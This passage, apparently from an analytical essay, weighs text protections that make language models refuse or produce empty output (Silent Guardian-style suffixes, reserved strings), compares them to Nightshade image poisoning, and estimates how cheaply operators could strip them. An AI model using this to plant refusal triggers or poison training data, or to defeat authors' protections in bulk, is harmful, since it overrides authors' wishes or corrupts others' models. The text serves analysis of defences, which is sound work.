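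Authors also have weaker methods than artists do for finding protective edits. Jain and colleagues found in 2023 that filters and paraphrasing worked much better against adversarial text than similar defences had against adversarial images, because searching over tokens is difficult. Search methods have improved since then. Silent Guardian's code is public, so anyone could use it to make training examples for a rewriter like ATINTER. At 12 minutes per text, 10,000 examples would take 2,000 hours on one graphics processor, and the faster settings would take much less time.

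It matters less that edits stop working over time if the author can replace them or the text needs only brief protection. An author who controls a website can replace the edits whenever a new model appears, and an assistant that fetches the live page gets the latest version. Copies that someone has already saved keep the old edits. Edits that last a month may be enough for a news report, which loses its value quickly, but not for a novel or for posts that reveal where someone lives.

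### Raising the cost of bulk processing

A protection that a determined reader can remove may still discourage people who process texts in bulk. *Nightshade* (2023) makes this argument for a tool that alters images so that a generator trained on them learns false associations. Anyone who wants to filter out the altered images has to check millions or billions of images. If a company does filter them out, it doesn't train on them, which is what their owners wanted.

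The second part of this argument also applies to text. If a company's software skips every document that produces an empty output, the author has succeeded. The cost argument is harder to apply because it depends on several conditions being true.

For the protection to hold up, countering it would have to take work for each document. Setting a minimum length doesn't, because the operator does it once for all documents. A provider can also cancel a reserved string for everyone in one update, as happened with Claude's. Refusal suffixes are harder to counter in this respect, since the operator may have to find and remove each one.

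The operator would also have to be unable to tell which documents need cleaning, but an empty output identifies them. If 1% of documents are protected, and cleaning and rerunning one costs three times as much as processing an ordinary document, the total bill rises by only 3%. When a document stops a model, the operator normally loses only that document. With Nightshade, the operator might notice the damage only after training an expensive model, and then wouldn't know which images had caused it.

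Finally, the protection works only if the text is not worth the effort of cleaning to the operator. That may be true of one page among a million that a company wants to summarise. It is unlikely when someone wants to copy a particular novel or profile a particular person, which are among the misuses that Silent Guardian is meant to prevent. The author also has to spend twelve minutes of computing on every short text, including those that nobody would have misused, while a reader can change a setting in far less time.
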